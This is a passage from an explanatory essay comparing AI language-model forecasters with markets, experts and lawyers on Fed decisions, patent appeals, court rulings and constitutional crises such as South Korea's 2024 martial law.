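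The simulated committee predicted a cut of only about 5 basis points at that meeting, which amounts to no change. It also predicted rises of about 23 to 38 basis points at four meetings in 2022 when the Fed raised rates by 75. The outcome Kalshi traders favored was correct at all five meetings. The comparison is not quite fair, because traders could act on every hint up to the day of the decision. Before the July 2025 meeting, for example, remarks by two governors raised the implied chance of a cut to 25 percent, and a strong jobs report then lowered it. Still, a client wants the best forecast available on the day, and in these cases that was the market price.

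Traders are less certain at longer range or when the Fed's direction is in dispute. About 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi's average error was close to that of the professional forecasters whom the New York Fed surveys. Before the July 2026 meeting, futures implied a two-thirds chance of a hold, and Kalshi's estimate was up to 10 percentage points higher, according to *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy* (Hoffman 2026). If models can add something, they are most likely to do so in these cases. The April forecasts are one of the few published attempts at long range, and their results are not very encouraging. They gave 3.75 percent for September, which counts as a rise by Kazinnik and Sinclair's scoring, and the Fed did raise rates that month. But they gave the same number for June, October and December, so they did not indicate when the rise would come.

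No completed test has compared an independent language-model forecast with market prices from the same moment over several Fed meetings. Kazinnik and Sinclair's record could become such a test, but it will cover only four meetings by the end of 2026. The next meeting is on 8 and 9 December, and in late October market prices implied a 78.4 percent chance of a quarter-point rise.

### Patent appeals

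The US Patent Trial and Appeal Board is a better test of forecasting than the Fed because it decides thousands of appeals a year, while Fed meetings are too rare to provide much evidence. After a patent examiner issues a final rejection, the applicant can file an appeal brief. The examiner answers, the applicant may reply, and the board issues a written decision. Models can be compared with patent attorneys, who have to advise clients whether an appeal is worth the fees.

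*PILOT-Bench* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains about 18,000 of these appeals, of which about 15,000 were prepared for testing language models. In one task, models predict the outcome, such as "affirmed" or "reversed". In the others, they identify the legal grounds in dispute and the procedural rules the board cited. The best commercial models had F1 scores above 0.75 at identifying the grounds, compared with about 0.56 for the best open model. An attorney would already know the grounds from the examiner's rejection, and these scores don't measure how well a model predicts who will win.

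The outcome task comes closer to forecasting but has the same flaw as many court benchmarks. The models read the parties' arguments as the board summarized them in its decision, not the original briefs. Jang and colleagues used a language model to remove sentences containing the board's own opinion, which should prevent the text from stating the result directly. But the board's choice of arguments may still show which side it favored. The decisions also date from 2009 to 2024, so a model may have been trained on some of them.

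Some older studies predicted an earlier step, whether the board would agree to review an existing patent after a challenge. A 2019 study by Love and colleagues used only facts about the patent, such as its length and the number of different words in its first claim. The task is a real forecast because these facts exist before the board acts, but it ignores the arguments.

Better legal material may not be enough to make a model a good forecaster. *PatRe* (2026) tested models on writing the patent office's decisions and applicants' replies. The models' writing was clear and professional, but their reasoning was much weaker. Giving them the correct references helped them cite the right sections of the law but did not consistently help them reach the examiner's actual decision.

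No study appears to compare a language model with patent attorneys on pending appeals. Such a study would need only the appeal brief, the examiner's answer and any reply from each case.

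## Can language models forecast constitutional crises?

Patent judges and central bankers decide on a routine, and the losing side accepts the result. In a constitutional crisis, one side may refuse to accept the result or may act outside the rules from the start. Scholars disagree about where to draw the line, so examples are more useful than a definition:

- A leader defies a court. In 2016 Poland's government refused to publish a ruling of the country's Constitutional Tribunal and treated it as having no force.
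- A legislature impeaches a president, which means that it brings formal charges that can end in removal from office.
- A government suspends normal law. Indira Gandhi ruled India under a state of emergency for 21 months from June 1975.
- A candidate disputes a transfer of power, as Donald Trump did after losing the US election of 2020.

Rules make forecasting easier as long as everyone follows them, because they fix who decides and how many votes it takes. At Trump's second impeachment trial, in February 2021, conviction needed the votes of 67 of the 100 senators. The Democrats and their allies held 50 seats, so 17 Republicans would have had to join them, and seven did. Anyone who knew the threshold and the party numbers could have forecast the acquittal with confidence.

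Constitutional rules are much less useful for forecasting whether a leader will break them or whether soldiers and police will carry out an unlawful order. They can also omit a point that turns out to matter. A language model can recall the voting thresholds in most constitutions, but people who intend to ignore them seldom say so publicly.

### How well political experts do

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing political experts in the 1980s, after noticing that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war. He collected predictions that events could prove right or wrong, then waited. Specialists turned out to be barely better than chimpanzees throwing darts, according to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

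Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 experts and tens of thousands of forecasts. Many questions offered three answers, roughly "no change", "more" and "less", so random guessing would be right a third of the time. People forecasting in their own specialty were about as accurate as well-read outsiders. The result most relevant to crises is that events the experts rated impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 percent of the time.

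Surveys of experts on threats to democracy are harder to check. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, regularly asks colleagues to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 67 after the 2024 election to 55 in February 2025. No later event can prove these ratings wrong, because they are judgments about the present. The group also asks how likely particular events are, and researchers can score those answers once the outcomes are known.

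Statistical models of coups and instability make testable forecasts. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Jack Goldstone and colleagues based their forecasts on a country's type of government, its infant mortality, armed conflict in neighboring states, and state discrimination against minorities. Two years in advance, their model distinguished countries that went on to suffer civil war or a collapse of democratic government from those that stayed stable, with more than 80 percent accuracy.

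That figure is less impressive when crises are rare. Suppose a forecaster applies a model of this quality to 1,000 countries, 20 of which will have a crisis. The model flags 16 of those 20, but also 196 of the 980 that will stay calm. Only 16 of its 212 warnings, about one in thirteen, are correct. A forecaster who always predicted calm would be right 98 percent of the time but would miss every crisis.

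Definitions also limit these models. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's widely used list of coups covers attempts by soldiers or other insiders to remove the sitting leader. It doesn't include cases where a president uses the army against the legislature.

### AI forecasters against the best humans

Language models have done far better on general questions about world events than we would expect of any forecaster, given how Tetlock's experts performed, and the evidence has changed quickly.

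Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve models on 464 questions about the second half of 2024 from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Each model received summaries of recent news. The best, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score (the average squared error, where lower is better) of 0.135. Lu concluded that the leading models were more accurate than the human crowd but much less accurate than experts.

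Neither comparison is sound. The crowd's score of 0.149 came from an earlier study with different questions, and a crowd in another study scored 0.121, better than o3. The experts' score of 0.023 was the median over their questions, whereas o3's was an average. The experts' average was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's, but they answered fewer than half of the questions. Their median is much lower than their average because they were close on most questions and badly wrong on a few.

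Metaculus runs fairer contests. It pays ten of its best forecasters, called Pros, to answer some of the same questions as AI bots, and it hides their answers from the bots. It then combines the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for the ten best bots. The Spring 2026 contest had 99 shared questions. The table shows the bot team's average score against the Pros. Zero means the teams tied, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

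| Contest | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The Summer 2026 gap was so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94 percent of the time. Still, four of the Pros individually beat every bot, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

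The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest, open to humans and bots, with about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July that humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI came third. Metaculus users then gave a bot a 15 percent chance of winning the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August a bot was leading and AIs held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such standings to exhibition matches. Alexander cites a September report in The Economist on the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans. The Cup is weaker evidence than the team contests because luck can strongly affect results over only fifty questions.

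### What ForecastBench measures

The best-known claim of parity rests on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who excel in forecasting tournaments. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, generated by a program from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events.

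ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the questions and converts it to an index:

Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

In October 2026 Harford reported forecasting scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialized AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. On this scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50 percent scores 50.

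In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* named Cassi AI's system as the best. That system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. Its overall performance was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', and it was the first system to rank above them on market questions, though only slightly. In an earlier post, the institute had extrapolated that parity would come in November 2026.

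The superforecasters, however, made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered later questions. The comparison therefore depends on the adjustment for question difficulty, which the institute acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. It has promised to collect new human forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and updated little, although they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the criticism is fair.

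A more important doubt for constitutional crises is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question, so a system can score well by staying close to it. In *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis of the results to August 2026, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they had received. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters showed signs of beating it. The benchmark's own test models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is hardly better than always answering 50 percent.

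Those test models had no news search, so 51.5 understates what a good system can do unaided. Still, the price on a popular question, such as who will win a presidential election, reflects the views of thousands of traders, while a question about whether a particular president will ignore a particular court may have no market until the dispute is in the headlines.

### How much of this concerns courts and governments

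The contests include political questions, but few resemble a constitutional crisis. Cup questions have included who would win an election in Nepal and whether the United States would attack Iran. Four of the seventeen categories in Metaculus's Spring 2026 contest are law, politics, geopolitics and elections, but the contest breaks down its scores by type of answer, not subject.

Lu found that most of the models did better on politics and government than on economics, with o3 scoring 0.120 and 0.135 respectively. But the political questions covered things like the date of a debate between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, or a candidate's approval rating on a given day. These events happen within established rules, and polls or schedules help to predict them.

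A 2025 Cup question on whether Thailand would have a military coup before September came closer. There was no coup, but on 29 August the Constitutional Court removed the prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra. A forecaster who gave the coup a very low probability would have scored well but could still have been completely surprised by the fall of the government. Forecasting a crisis therefore depends on someone first thinking of the right question.

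AI systems have one clear advantage on such questions, which is that they can quickly read official documents from many countries. De Neufville describes Preseen's system interpreting election results in Amharic from files published by Ethiopia's election board. A human forecaster who doesn't read Amharic might need days. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan nevertheless predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans on geopolitical events. They think that much of the remaining error comes from chance, which reading more can't reduce. So far, the best systems have caught up with the best humans but haven't clearly passed them. That fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view, but it would also fit if the systems are still improving and happened to draw level in 2026.

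### South Korea, December 2024 to April 2025

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025. The events in between show which parts of a crisis a careful reader of the rules could have forecast.

The declaration itself was the hardest part. South Korea had not been under martial law since it became a democracy in 1987. Laplace's rule of succession, an old method for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened, adds one imaginary occurrence and one imaginary non-occurrence to the record. After 37 quiet years it gives

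(0 + 1) / (37 + 2) = 2.6 percent a year.

Goldstone's four facts would also have made South Korea, a rich democracy with very low infant mortality, look safe. But in August 2024 Kim Min-seok, an opposition lawmaker, publicly warned that Yoon's circle was preparing for martial law and pointed to the president's choice of defense minister. Yoon's office dismissed the claim. Kim gave no probability, and opposition politicians make many alarming claims that come to nothing, so a forecaster would have had to judge how credible this one was.

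Once Yoon had declared martial law, the constitution made the outcome much easier to forecast. It requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the 300 members of the National Assembly demand it. Yoon's opponents held 192 seats, so the vote was certain to pass if enough of them could reach the chamber. Soldiers had entered the building, but within about three hours 190 members had got in, and all of them voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn. Forecasters could not tell from the rule how the soldiers would behave, however, and a more determined force might have prevented the vote.

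Impeaching Yoon required 200 votes, eight more than the opposition had. On 7 December almost all of his party walked out, and the motion failed. A week later it passed with 204 votes. A forecaster could have worked out from the seat count that eight defectors were needed, but only news from inside the ruling party could have shown whether that many members would defect.

The case then went to the Constitutional Court, where removal takes at least six votes. The court normally has nine justices, but three seats were empty, so a single vote for Yoon would have saved him. On 31 December the acting president, Choi Sang-mok, appointed two more justices. Suppose that each justice independently had a 90 percent chance of voting for removal. With six justices, the chance of removal would be

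0.9⁶ = 53 percent.

With eight justices, any six votes were enough, and the chance would be

0.9⁸ + 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷ + 28 × 0.1² × 0.9⁶ = 96 percent.

Justices influence each other, so the real change was probably smaller, but the two appointments clearly mattered. Choi's predecessor as acting president, Han Duck-soo, had declined to make them, and the parties disagreed about whether an acting president could. A forecaster who focused on the evidence against Yoon would have missed one of the main uncertainties.

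Precedent was a mixed guide to Yoon Suk Yeol's impeachment. South Korea's Constitutional Court had decided two earlier presidential impeachments, restoring Roh Moo-hyun to office in 2004 and removing Park Geun-hye by 8–0 in 2017. It ruled 14 days after the last hearing in Roh's case and 11 days after in Park's, but took 38 days in Yoon's. Many commentators suspected that the justices had split 5–3, which would have returned Yoon to power, but the court removed him by 8–0. Language models made a similar mistake about the US Supreme Court in October Term 2025, predicting too many divided decisions.

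Today's models have read about the outcome, so they can't forecast it, and telling them to ignore what they know doesn't solve the problem. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review, cites research that found a 52 percent gap in Brier scores when language models had to pretend not to know what had happened. Forecasts recorded before the outcome was known would avoid this problem, but the best bots of late 2024 were well behind the Pros on ordinary questions.

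### Why rare events resist testing

Even a forecaster with a long record is hard to evaluate on rare events like Yoon's declaration of martial law. Suppose an event has a 2 percent chance of happening, and Dana always forecasts 2 percent while Emil always forecasts 5 percent. Emil's forecast is two and a half times the true chance, which would matter a lot to an insurer or an embassy, but their Brier scores would be almost the same.

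If the event doesn't happen, Emil's squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025 and Dana's is 0.02² = 0.0004, so Dana is ahead by 0.0021. If it does happen, Emil's error is 0.95² = 0.9025 and Dana's is 0.98² = 0.9604, so Emil is ahead by 0.0579. Dana's average lead per question is therefore

0.98 × 0.0021 − 0.02 × 0.0579 = 0.0009.

Luck moves the result much more than that. The lead takes one of two values that are 0.06 apart, and the second occurs 2 percent of the time, so its standard deviation is

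0.06 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.0084.

Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.0084 / √*n*. For the expected lead to equal two standard errors,

0.0009 = 2 × 0.0084 / √*n*

√*n* = 18.7, so *n* ≈ 350.

About seven of the 350 events would happen. Even with 350 questions, the observed lead would be less than two standard errors about half the time, so a reliable verdict would require considerably more questions. With only ten, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one event happens, and a single event would put Emil, the worse forecaster, ahead.

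The same relative error takes far fewer questions to detect on common events. If the true chance is 20 percent and Emil says 50 percent, he is again two and a half times too high, but about 28 questions are enough.

A researcher could not find 350 independent constitutional crises to ask about. They could ask one question about each of roughly 190 countries in each of two years, but the questions would not be independent, since a war or a financial crash can destabilize several governments at once. The chance of a crisis also varies widely from country to country, and political scientists may disagree afterwards about which events counted as crises.

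Existing contests contain many questions with extreme probabilities. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five points of zero or 100 percent. A system that repeats a price of 2 percent will usually score well on such questions, but its score is weak evidence of whether it would notice that the price should be 10 percent.

Some habits that help bots win contests may hurt them when they forecast constitutional crises. Metaculus tells its bots, in their standard prompt, that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome", because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most questions, but it would have produced a very low forecast for South Korea in November 2024. That forecast may even have been correct, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. In the survey of bot makers that *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes,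 38 percent of the prize winners in the Fall 2025 contest limited how extreme their forecasts could be, probably because one confident mistake can erase a season's gains. A bot with a minimum forecast of 3 percent has to give the same forecast for a country at 2 percent risk as for one at 0.1 percent.

Researchers could work around the shortage by testing forecasters on more common events from the same kind of dispute, such as whether a government will meet a court's deadline, whether a minister will survive a confidence vote or how many members of a ruling party will defect. A few dozen such questions could be enough to identify a bad forecaster. A good record would be encouraging but not decisive, because most of the questions would still involve people who follow the rules.

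### "What if" questions

Much of what governments and companies want to know about a crisis is conditional. They want to know how likely a court is to rule against a president, and also whether the president will obey if it does.

About a year before Alexander's November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand what the questions meant. Experts Alexander interviewed expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the best superforecasters, but would not guess whether it is better or worse than an average intelligent person. The institute expects results from a new test within months. Three AI forecasting companies, FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, already offer conditional forecasts to customers.

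Conditional questions are also slower to score. If a court has a 5 percent chance of ordering a president out of office, a question about how the president would respond has a 95 percent chance of never having an answer. A researcher would have to ask roughly 7,000 such questions to collect 350 answers. Prediction markets have the same problem because they have to refund traders when the condition isn't met, and few offer such bets.

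A correct conditional forecast may still mislead a decision maker. Legislatures tend to impeach presidents in countries that are already in turmoil, so "if the legislature impeaches, violence is likely" could be true even if impeachment made violence less likely. Someone deciding how to vote needs to know the effect of the vote, but no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. Experts suggested to Alexander that an AI could approximate the effect by forecasting every combination of the relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI.

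To find out whether this works, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times, so they can measure the decision's effect and compare it with a model's forecast. This can test whether a model distinguishes a cause from a coincidence, but not whether it can forecast if people will obey a constitutional court, because the game doesn't have one.

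## What do insiders know that a model does not?

In a constitutional crisis, the information forecasters lack is usually what somebody privately intends to do. An ordinary court case has a similar gap, but it is easier to say who knows what and when. The table follows the tariff case from the government's main brief to the ruling.

| Date | Event | What the public learned | What only some people knew |
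|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | The government filed its main brief | The government's arguments | The advocates knew their clients' aims and their own doubts |
| 20 October | The challengers filed theirs | The other side's arguments | The same |
| 5 November | Oral argument | The justices' questions | Each justice knew which way they were leaning |
| About 7 November | Private conference | Nothing | The justices knew the preliminary vote |
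| November to February | The justices circulated drafts | Press commentary and market prices | The justices, their clerks and some staff knew the likely result and the reasons |
| 20 February 2026 | Ruling | The result, the votes and the reasons | How the justices had reached agreement |

A language model that can search the web has access to everything in the third column. The advocates knew only a little more than that, because an appeal rests on a record that both sides have already filed. If they forecast better than a model, it must be mostly because they have spent months thinking about the case.

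### Lawyers predicting their own cases

Advocates' forecasts are easier to study in trial courts, where thousands of lawyers have cases pending at once. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked lawyers across the United States to pick a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the probability of doing at least that well. After the cases ended, the researchers compared 481 lawyers' results with their goals.

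On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64 percent chance of meeting their goals and met them 57 percent of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. The errors were larger at the extremes. Lawyers who put their chances at 45 percent or lower estimated 27 percent on average, but 48 percent succeeded. Among those who were 86 to 100 percent confident, 70 percent succeeded.

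The most confident group's estimates were at least 59 points higher than the least confident group's, but its success rate was only 22 points higher. The lawyers could tell their stronger cases from their weaker ones, but they greatly overestimated the difference.

Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as the others. The researchers asked some lawyers to list reasons they might fail before giving a probability, but their average estimate was the same as everyone else's. Lawyers for civil plaintiffs were the most overconfident, with an average estimate of 65 percent and a success rate of 52 percent. Lawyers for civil defendants gave the same average estimate and succeeded 63 percent of the time.

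Representing a side seems to be enough to cause this optimism. In experiments that George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues ran in the 1990s, students randomly assigned to one side of a dispute overestimated the strength of that side's case. Part of lawyers' optimism could also come from taking cases they believe in.

When the researchers called the lawyers back, 66 percent remembered meeting their goal, but only 57 percent had. Carter Phillips's guess that he correctly predicts 90 percent of the Supreme Court cases he argues also relies on memory, which is a further reason to doubt it.

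The study is imperfect evidence about forecasting courts. Only 31 percent of the cases went to trial and 59 percent settled, so the lawyers were partly predicting their own negotiations. It still suggests that a model could give clients a more useful probability than their own lawyer, even if the model knew less about the case, because lawyers' estimates are so poorly calibrated. No study appears to compare lawyers and models on the same cases.

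### The side that gets more questions

Oral argument is the only time the justices show some of their thinking in public. John Roberts, now the Chief Justice, examined 28 cases, half from the 1980 term and half from 2003, and found that the justices asked the losing side more questions in 24 of them.

*Inferring the Winning Party in the Supreme Court* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2010) tests whether a party is less likely to win when the justices ask it more questions than its opponent, using 2,952 cases from the 1979 to 2007 terms. Petitioners won 62 percent of the cases overall, 71 percent when the justices asked them fewer questions than the respondent, and 53 percent when the justices asked them more.

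The pattern is real but much weaker than Roberts's sample suggested. Each side got more questions in about half of the cases. A rule that the side with more questions loses would have been right 71 percent of the time when the respondent got more and 47 percent when the petitioner did, or about 59 percent overall. Always picking the petitioner would have been right 62 percent of the time. Counting questions never changes the best guess, because a petitioner who gets more questions is still a slight favorite. It improves the probabilities only slightly, lowering the Brier score from about 0.236 to 0.228. The gap between the 86 percent in Roberts's sample and 59 percent is too large to be luck alone, so his sample or his way of counting was probably unusual.

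The size of the gap in questions between the two sides is more informative than which side got more. Each side averaged 56 questions, and the losing side got only about four to seven more than the winner. But the gap was wider when the justices' votes were more lopsided.

Epstein and colleagues offer several explanations for this pattern of questions. A justice may ask again after a poor answer, or use questions to test a doubt about one side that arose while reading the briefs. A justice who has nearly decided may also use the lawyer to make points to colleagues, since discussion at the conference is usually brief and justices are reluctant to argue sharply with one another. All of these would lead to the same pattern, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which is right.

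Ten questions from a justice who talks constantly mean less than ten from one who rarely speaks, which a raw count ignores. Feldman therefore designed a test that includes measures adjusted for each justice, using the 56 signed decisions of OT2025 and their 495 individual votes. It also counts the words and speaking turns that the justices directed at each side. The test compares all of these with Martin–Quinn scores, which place the justices on a left-right scale based on their votes, and with always predicting that the petitioner wins.

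Oral argument in the tariff case did not predict the result in any simple way based on the Court's two ideological wings, according to Empirical SCOTUS's *What Oral Argument Convey About The 2025/2026 Supreme Court Term* (2026). The majority consisted of three conservative justices and all three liberals.

Oral argument may be a better guide to an opinion's reasoning than to its result. Legalytics' *When the Transcript Predicts the Opinion*, published on the same site as Feldman's test, compares 57 arguments from October Term 2025 with the opinions that followed and scores how closely they match, out of 100. The average was 88.55, and only one case scored below 80. In *Abouammo v. United States*, for example, the dispute was about where prosecutors could try a man for falsifying a document, which he created in Seattle to mislead an investigation in San Francisco. The question of which act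 was essential to the crime came up repeatedly at argument, and the Court decided the case on that point.

The high scores partly reflect hindsight, because a scorer who has read the opinion knows what to look for in the transcript. The article also cites strong correlations between the total score and its components as validation, but a total usually correlates with its parts. *Chatrie* scored 87.8 even though observers misjudged the outcome from the argument, so a lawyer could have listed most of the issues in that opinion in advance and still picked the wrong winner.

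### What the transcripts gave the Experience Model

Stiglitz measured the value of oral argument by training a second version of his model without the transcripts. This version, which did slightly worse on OT2024 cases than always predicting reversal, got 70 percent of votes right, four percentage points below the full model. Most of its lost accuracy on cases came from affirmances. It correctly identified only three, compared with seven for the full model.

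The transcripts raised accuracy by at least ten points for Justices Jackson, Sotomayor and Gorsuch, and modestly for Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kagan. Accuracy barely improved for Justices Kavanaugh, Alito, Thomas and Barrett.

Stiglitz suggests two reasons why argument transcripts may help a model more with some justices than with others. Some justices may be more open at argument about how they will vote. Others may have views so intricate that a model needs the argument to apply them to a new case. He thinks the first reason fits Jackson and Sotomayor, whose votes the model predicted about as well as other justices' without the transcripts. He thinks the second fits Gorsuch, whose votes the model predicted correctly only about 55 percent of the time until it had the transcripts. Brady Kelly, the FantasySCOTUS champion, also predicted Gorsuch's votes well only after the argument.

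The differences between the other justices are less certain. Each justice cast about 56 votes in the test, so a difference of ten percentage points is five or six votes. A small real gain for Alito or Barrett could easily have gone unnoticed.

Transcripts also leave out how the justices sound. Dietrich, Enos and Sen (2019), in *Emotional Arousal Predicts Voting on the US Supreme Court*, found that the pitch of a justice's voice provides information about their attitudes beyond the words. A model that reads only the transcript misses this information, which a reporter in the courtroom can hear. It isn't private, though, because the Court publishes recordings of its arguments, and a model that can process audio could use them.

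### The coach called Harvey

Neal Katyal, who argued the tariff case for the businesses, has claimed that AI can predict how an argument will go. In a TED talk, he said he had prepared with Harvey, an AI system he built with a legal AI company and trained on 25 years of the justices' questions and everything they had written. He said it predicted Justice Gorsuch's question about the taxing power, Justice Kavanaugh's about tariffs and embargoes, and Justice Barrett's about refunds. A month before the argument, it predicted that Barrett would ask about license fees.

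Greil (2026) points out in *Some Technical Questions About SCOTUS AI* that Katyal did not say how many questions the system predicted in total or how many predictions were wrong. The arguments that Epstein and colleagues studied had about 112 questions each, so anyone who wrote down fifty plausible questions would get some right.

Greil also argues that the license-fee prediction may have been easy. The Federal Circuit's decision had already discussed *Algonquin*, an earlier Supreme Court case about license fees on imported oil. The government's brief, filed about two weeks before the prediction, tried to distinguish that case. At the argument, "license" and its variants came up more than a hundred times, and several justices pursued the point. If the system had read the brief, it did not need 25 years of questions to make the prediction. Greil has an interest in the subject because he built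 his own tool for preparing arguments, but anyone can check the dates.

Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton and Stanford tested this kind of system more carefully in *Facts & Fictions*. They gave simulators the facts of a case, the legal question and the transcript up to a certain point, then asked what a particular justice would say next. Law students and other evaluators often found the simulated questions as compelling as the real ones. Most of the simulators raised more than 60 percent of the justices' issues in broad terms, but even the best covered at most 41 percent when the researchers looked for specific details.

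Those two figures make Katyal's account believable but less impressive. A good simulator will often predict the right topic, and people who remember the topic may later describe the match as almost word for word.

The simulators were also too agreeable. They objected less than 10 percent of the time when an advocate switched sides mid-argument. They almost never asked hypothetical questions, which the justices use to find out how far a proposed rule would reach.

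Katyal said that the system, besides predicting questions, had identified how the Chief Justice could vote for his side. That is a forecast of a vote, which Greil points out is a different task. Katyal described it after the ruling and gave no probability, so nobody can score it. Even if the forecast was right, it matched the betting markets.

### A leaked draft

After the conference, the advocates know no more about the vote than the public does. The justices and their staff are supposed to keep the vote secret until the ruling, and they nearly always have. On 2 May 2022, Politico published a draft opinion by Justice Alito in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* that would overrule *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognized a constitutional right to abortion. The Court confirmed the next day that the draft was authentic. On 24 June it overruled *Roe* in an opinion that kept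 most of the draft's text.

The leaked draft opinion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* gave the public information that normally only insiders have, 53 days before the Court ruled. The draft changed expectations about the reasoning more than about the winner. After the argument in December 2021, most observers already expected the Court to uphold Mississippi's ban on most abortions after 15 weeks, which meant reversing the lower court. They were less sure whether the justices would overrule *Roe* completely. A model that predicted "reverse" would have been correct whether or not the Court overruled *Roe*, so its forecast would have been of little use to people planning for the consequences.

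The draft did not make the result certain, because justices can change their votes before a ruling, but it was far better evidence than anything a model could have inferred from the briefs. The Court's investigators later found that 82 employees, in addition to the justices, had access to it.

### Betting on rulings

People with such knowledge can profit from it on prediction markets without talking to a reporter. Early in 2026, Kalshi's prices implied a 72 percent chance that the Court would rule against Trump's tariffs. Someone who knew the vote could have paid about 72 cents for a contract worth a dollar after the ruling, a return of 39 percent.

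If insiders had traded heavily, the market's estimate of the government's chances should have fallen toward zero after the justices' private conference in November, when they probably voted. Traders on Kalshi had already cut the estimate by 20 points, to about 25 percent, after the public argument. Some weeks later, Fox Business' *Prediction market traders bet against Trump's tariffs as Supreme Court ruling looms* reported an estimate of 28 percent on both Kalshi and Polymarket. In early February, about three months after the conference, Polymarket's estimate was still around 25 percent.

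This is good evidence against large-scale insider trading on the ruling. It does not rule out a few small bets, which would have gone unnoticed because traders had already exchanged more than $2.4 million on Polymarket alone.

Good Judgment's superforecasters did slightly better than the market on this case. By early February, they gave the administration about an 80 percent chance of losing on its "reciprocal" tariffs, one of the groups of tariffs in dispute, according to Good Judgment's *One Question, Two Tariffs*. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.04, compared with about 0.06 for Polymarket's. One ruling cannot show who forecasts better, and Good Judgment considers the gap less interesting than the wording of the questions. Polymarket asked about all the tariffs together, so if the ruling had struck down only some of them, traders could have ended up arguing over who had won.

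Insiders have allegedly traded on other kinds of secrets. Prosecutors charged a US soldier who made hundreds of thousands of dollars by betting on the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Courthouse News reported. They also charged a Google employee with using inside information to make more than $1 million from bets on what people were searching for, according to Good Morning America. No prosecutor appears to have brought a similar case over a court ruling.

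In May, Fix the Court (2026), a group that campaigns for judicial reform, asked the Supreme Court and the lower federal courts to ban judges and their staff from using prediction markets. It thinks judges and staff who bet on their own cases would already be violating their codes of conduct. It also argues that recent leaks to the press show some people in the judiciary may be trying to benefit from what they know. The leaks are a reason for a rule, but they are not evidence of trading.

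### What courts let forecasters see

Courts can decide how much information outsiders get. Stiglitz thinks they may want to limit it if forecasts become very accurate, because people might stop bringing cases that a model predicts they will lose. Thurgood Marshall, who led the legal challenge to school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*, doubted that a majority of the justices was ready to overturn the precedent that allowed it. A model trained on the Court's earlier decisions would probably have predicted that he would lose. Judges could also feel pressure to agree with a forecast. Chief Justice Roberts said in March 2026 that ruling against a confident AI prediction might take "a great deal of courage".

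The simplest control is the date when a court names the judges. Federal appeals courts usually hear cases in panels of three, and the lawyers don't know which three until the court announces them. The D.C. Circuit announces the panel about two months before the argument, hoping some parties will settle once they know their judges. The Eighth Circuit gives about a month's notice, and many others give one or two weeks. The Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits wait until the morning of the argument.

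Suppose a court has twelve judges, and in a particular case six of them each have an 80 percent chance of voting to reverse and the other six each have a 20 percent chance. Before the court names the three-judge panel, the best forecast is a 50 percent chance of reversal. If all three judges come from the first group, the chance of at least two votes to reverse rises to 90 percent. It is 70 percent if two do, 30 percent if one does, and 10 percent if none do. A forecaster can make this adjustment two months before argument for a D.C. Circuit case, but at the Fourth Circuit only the judges and staff who know the assignments can make it before the day of argument.

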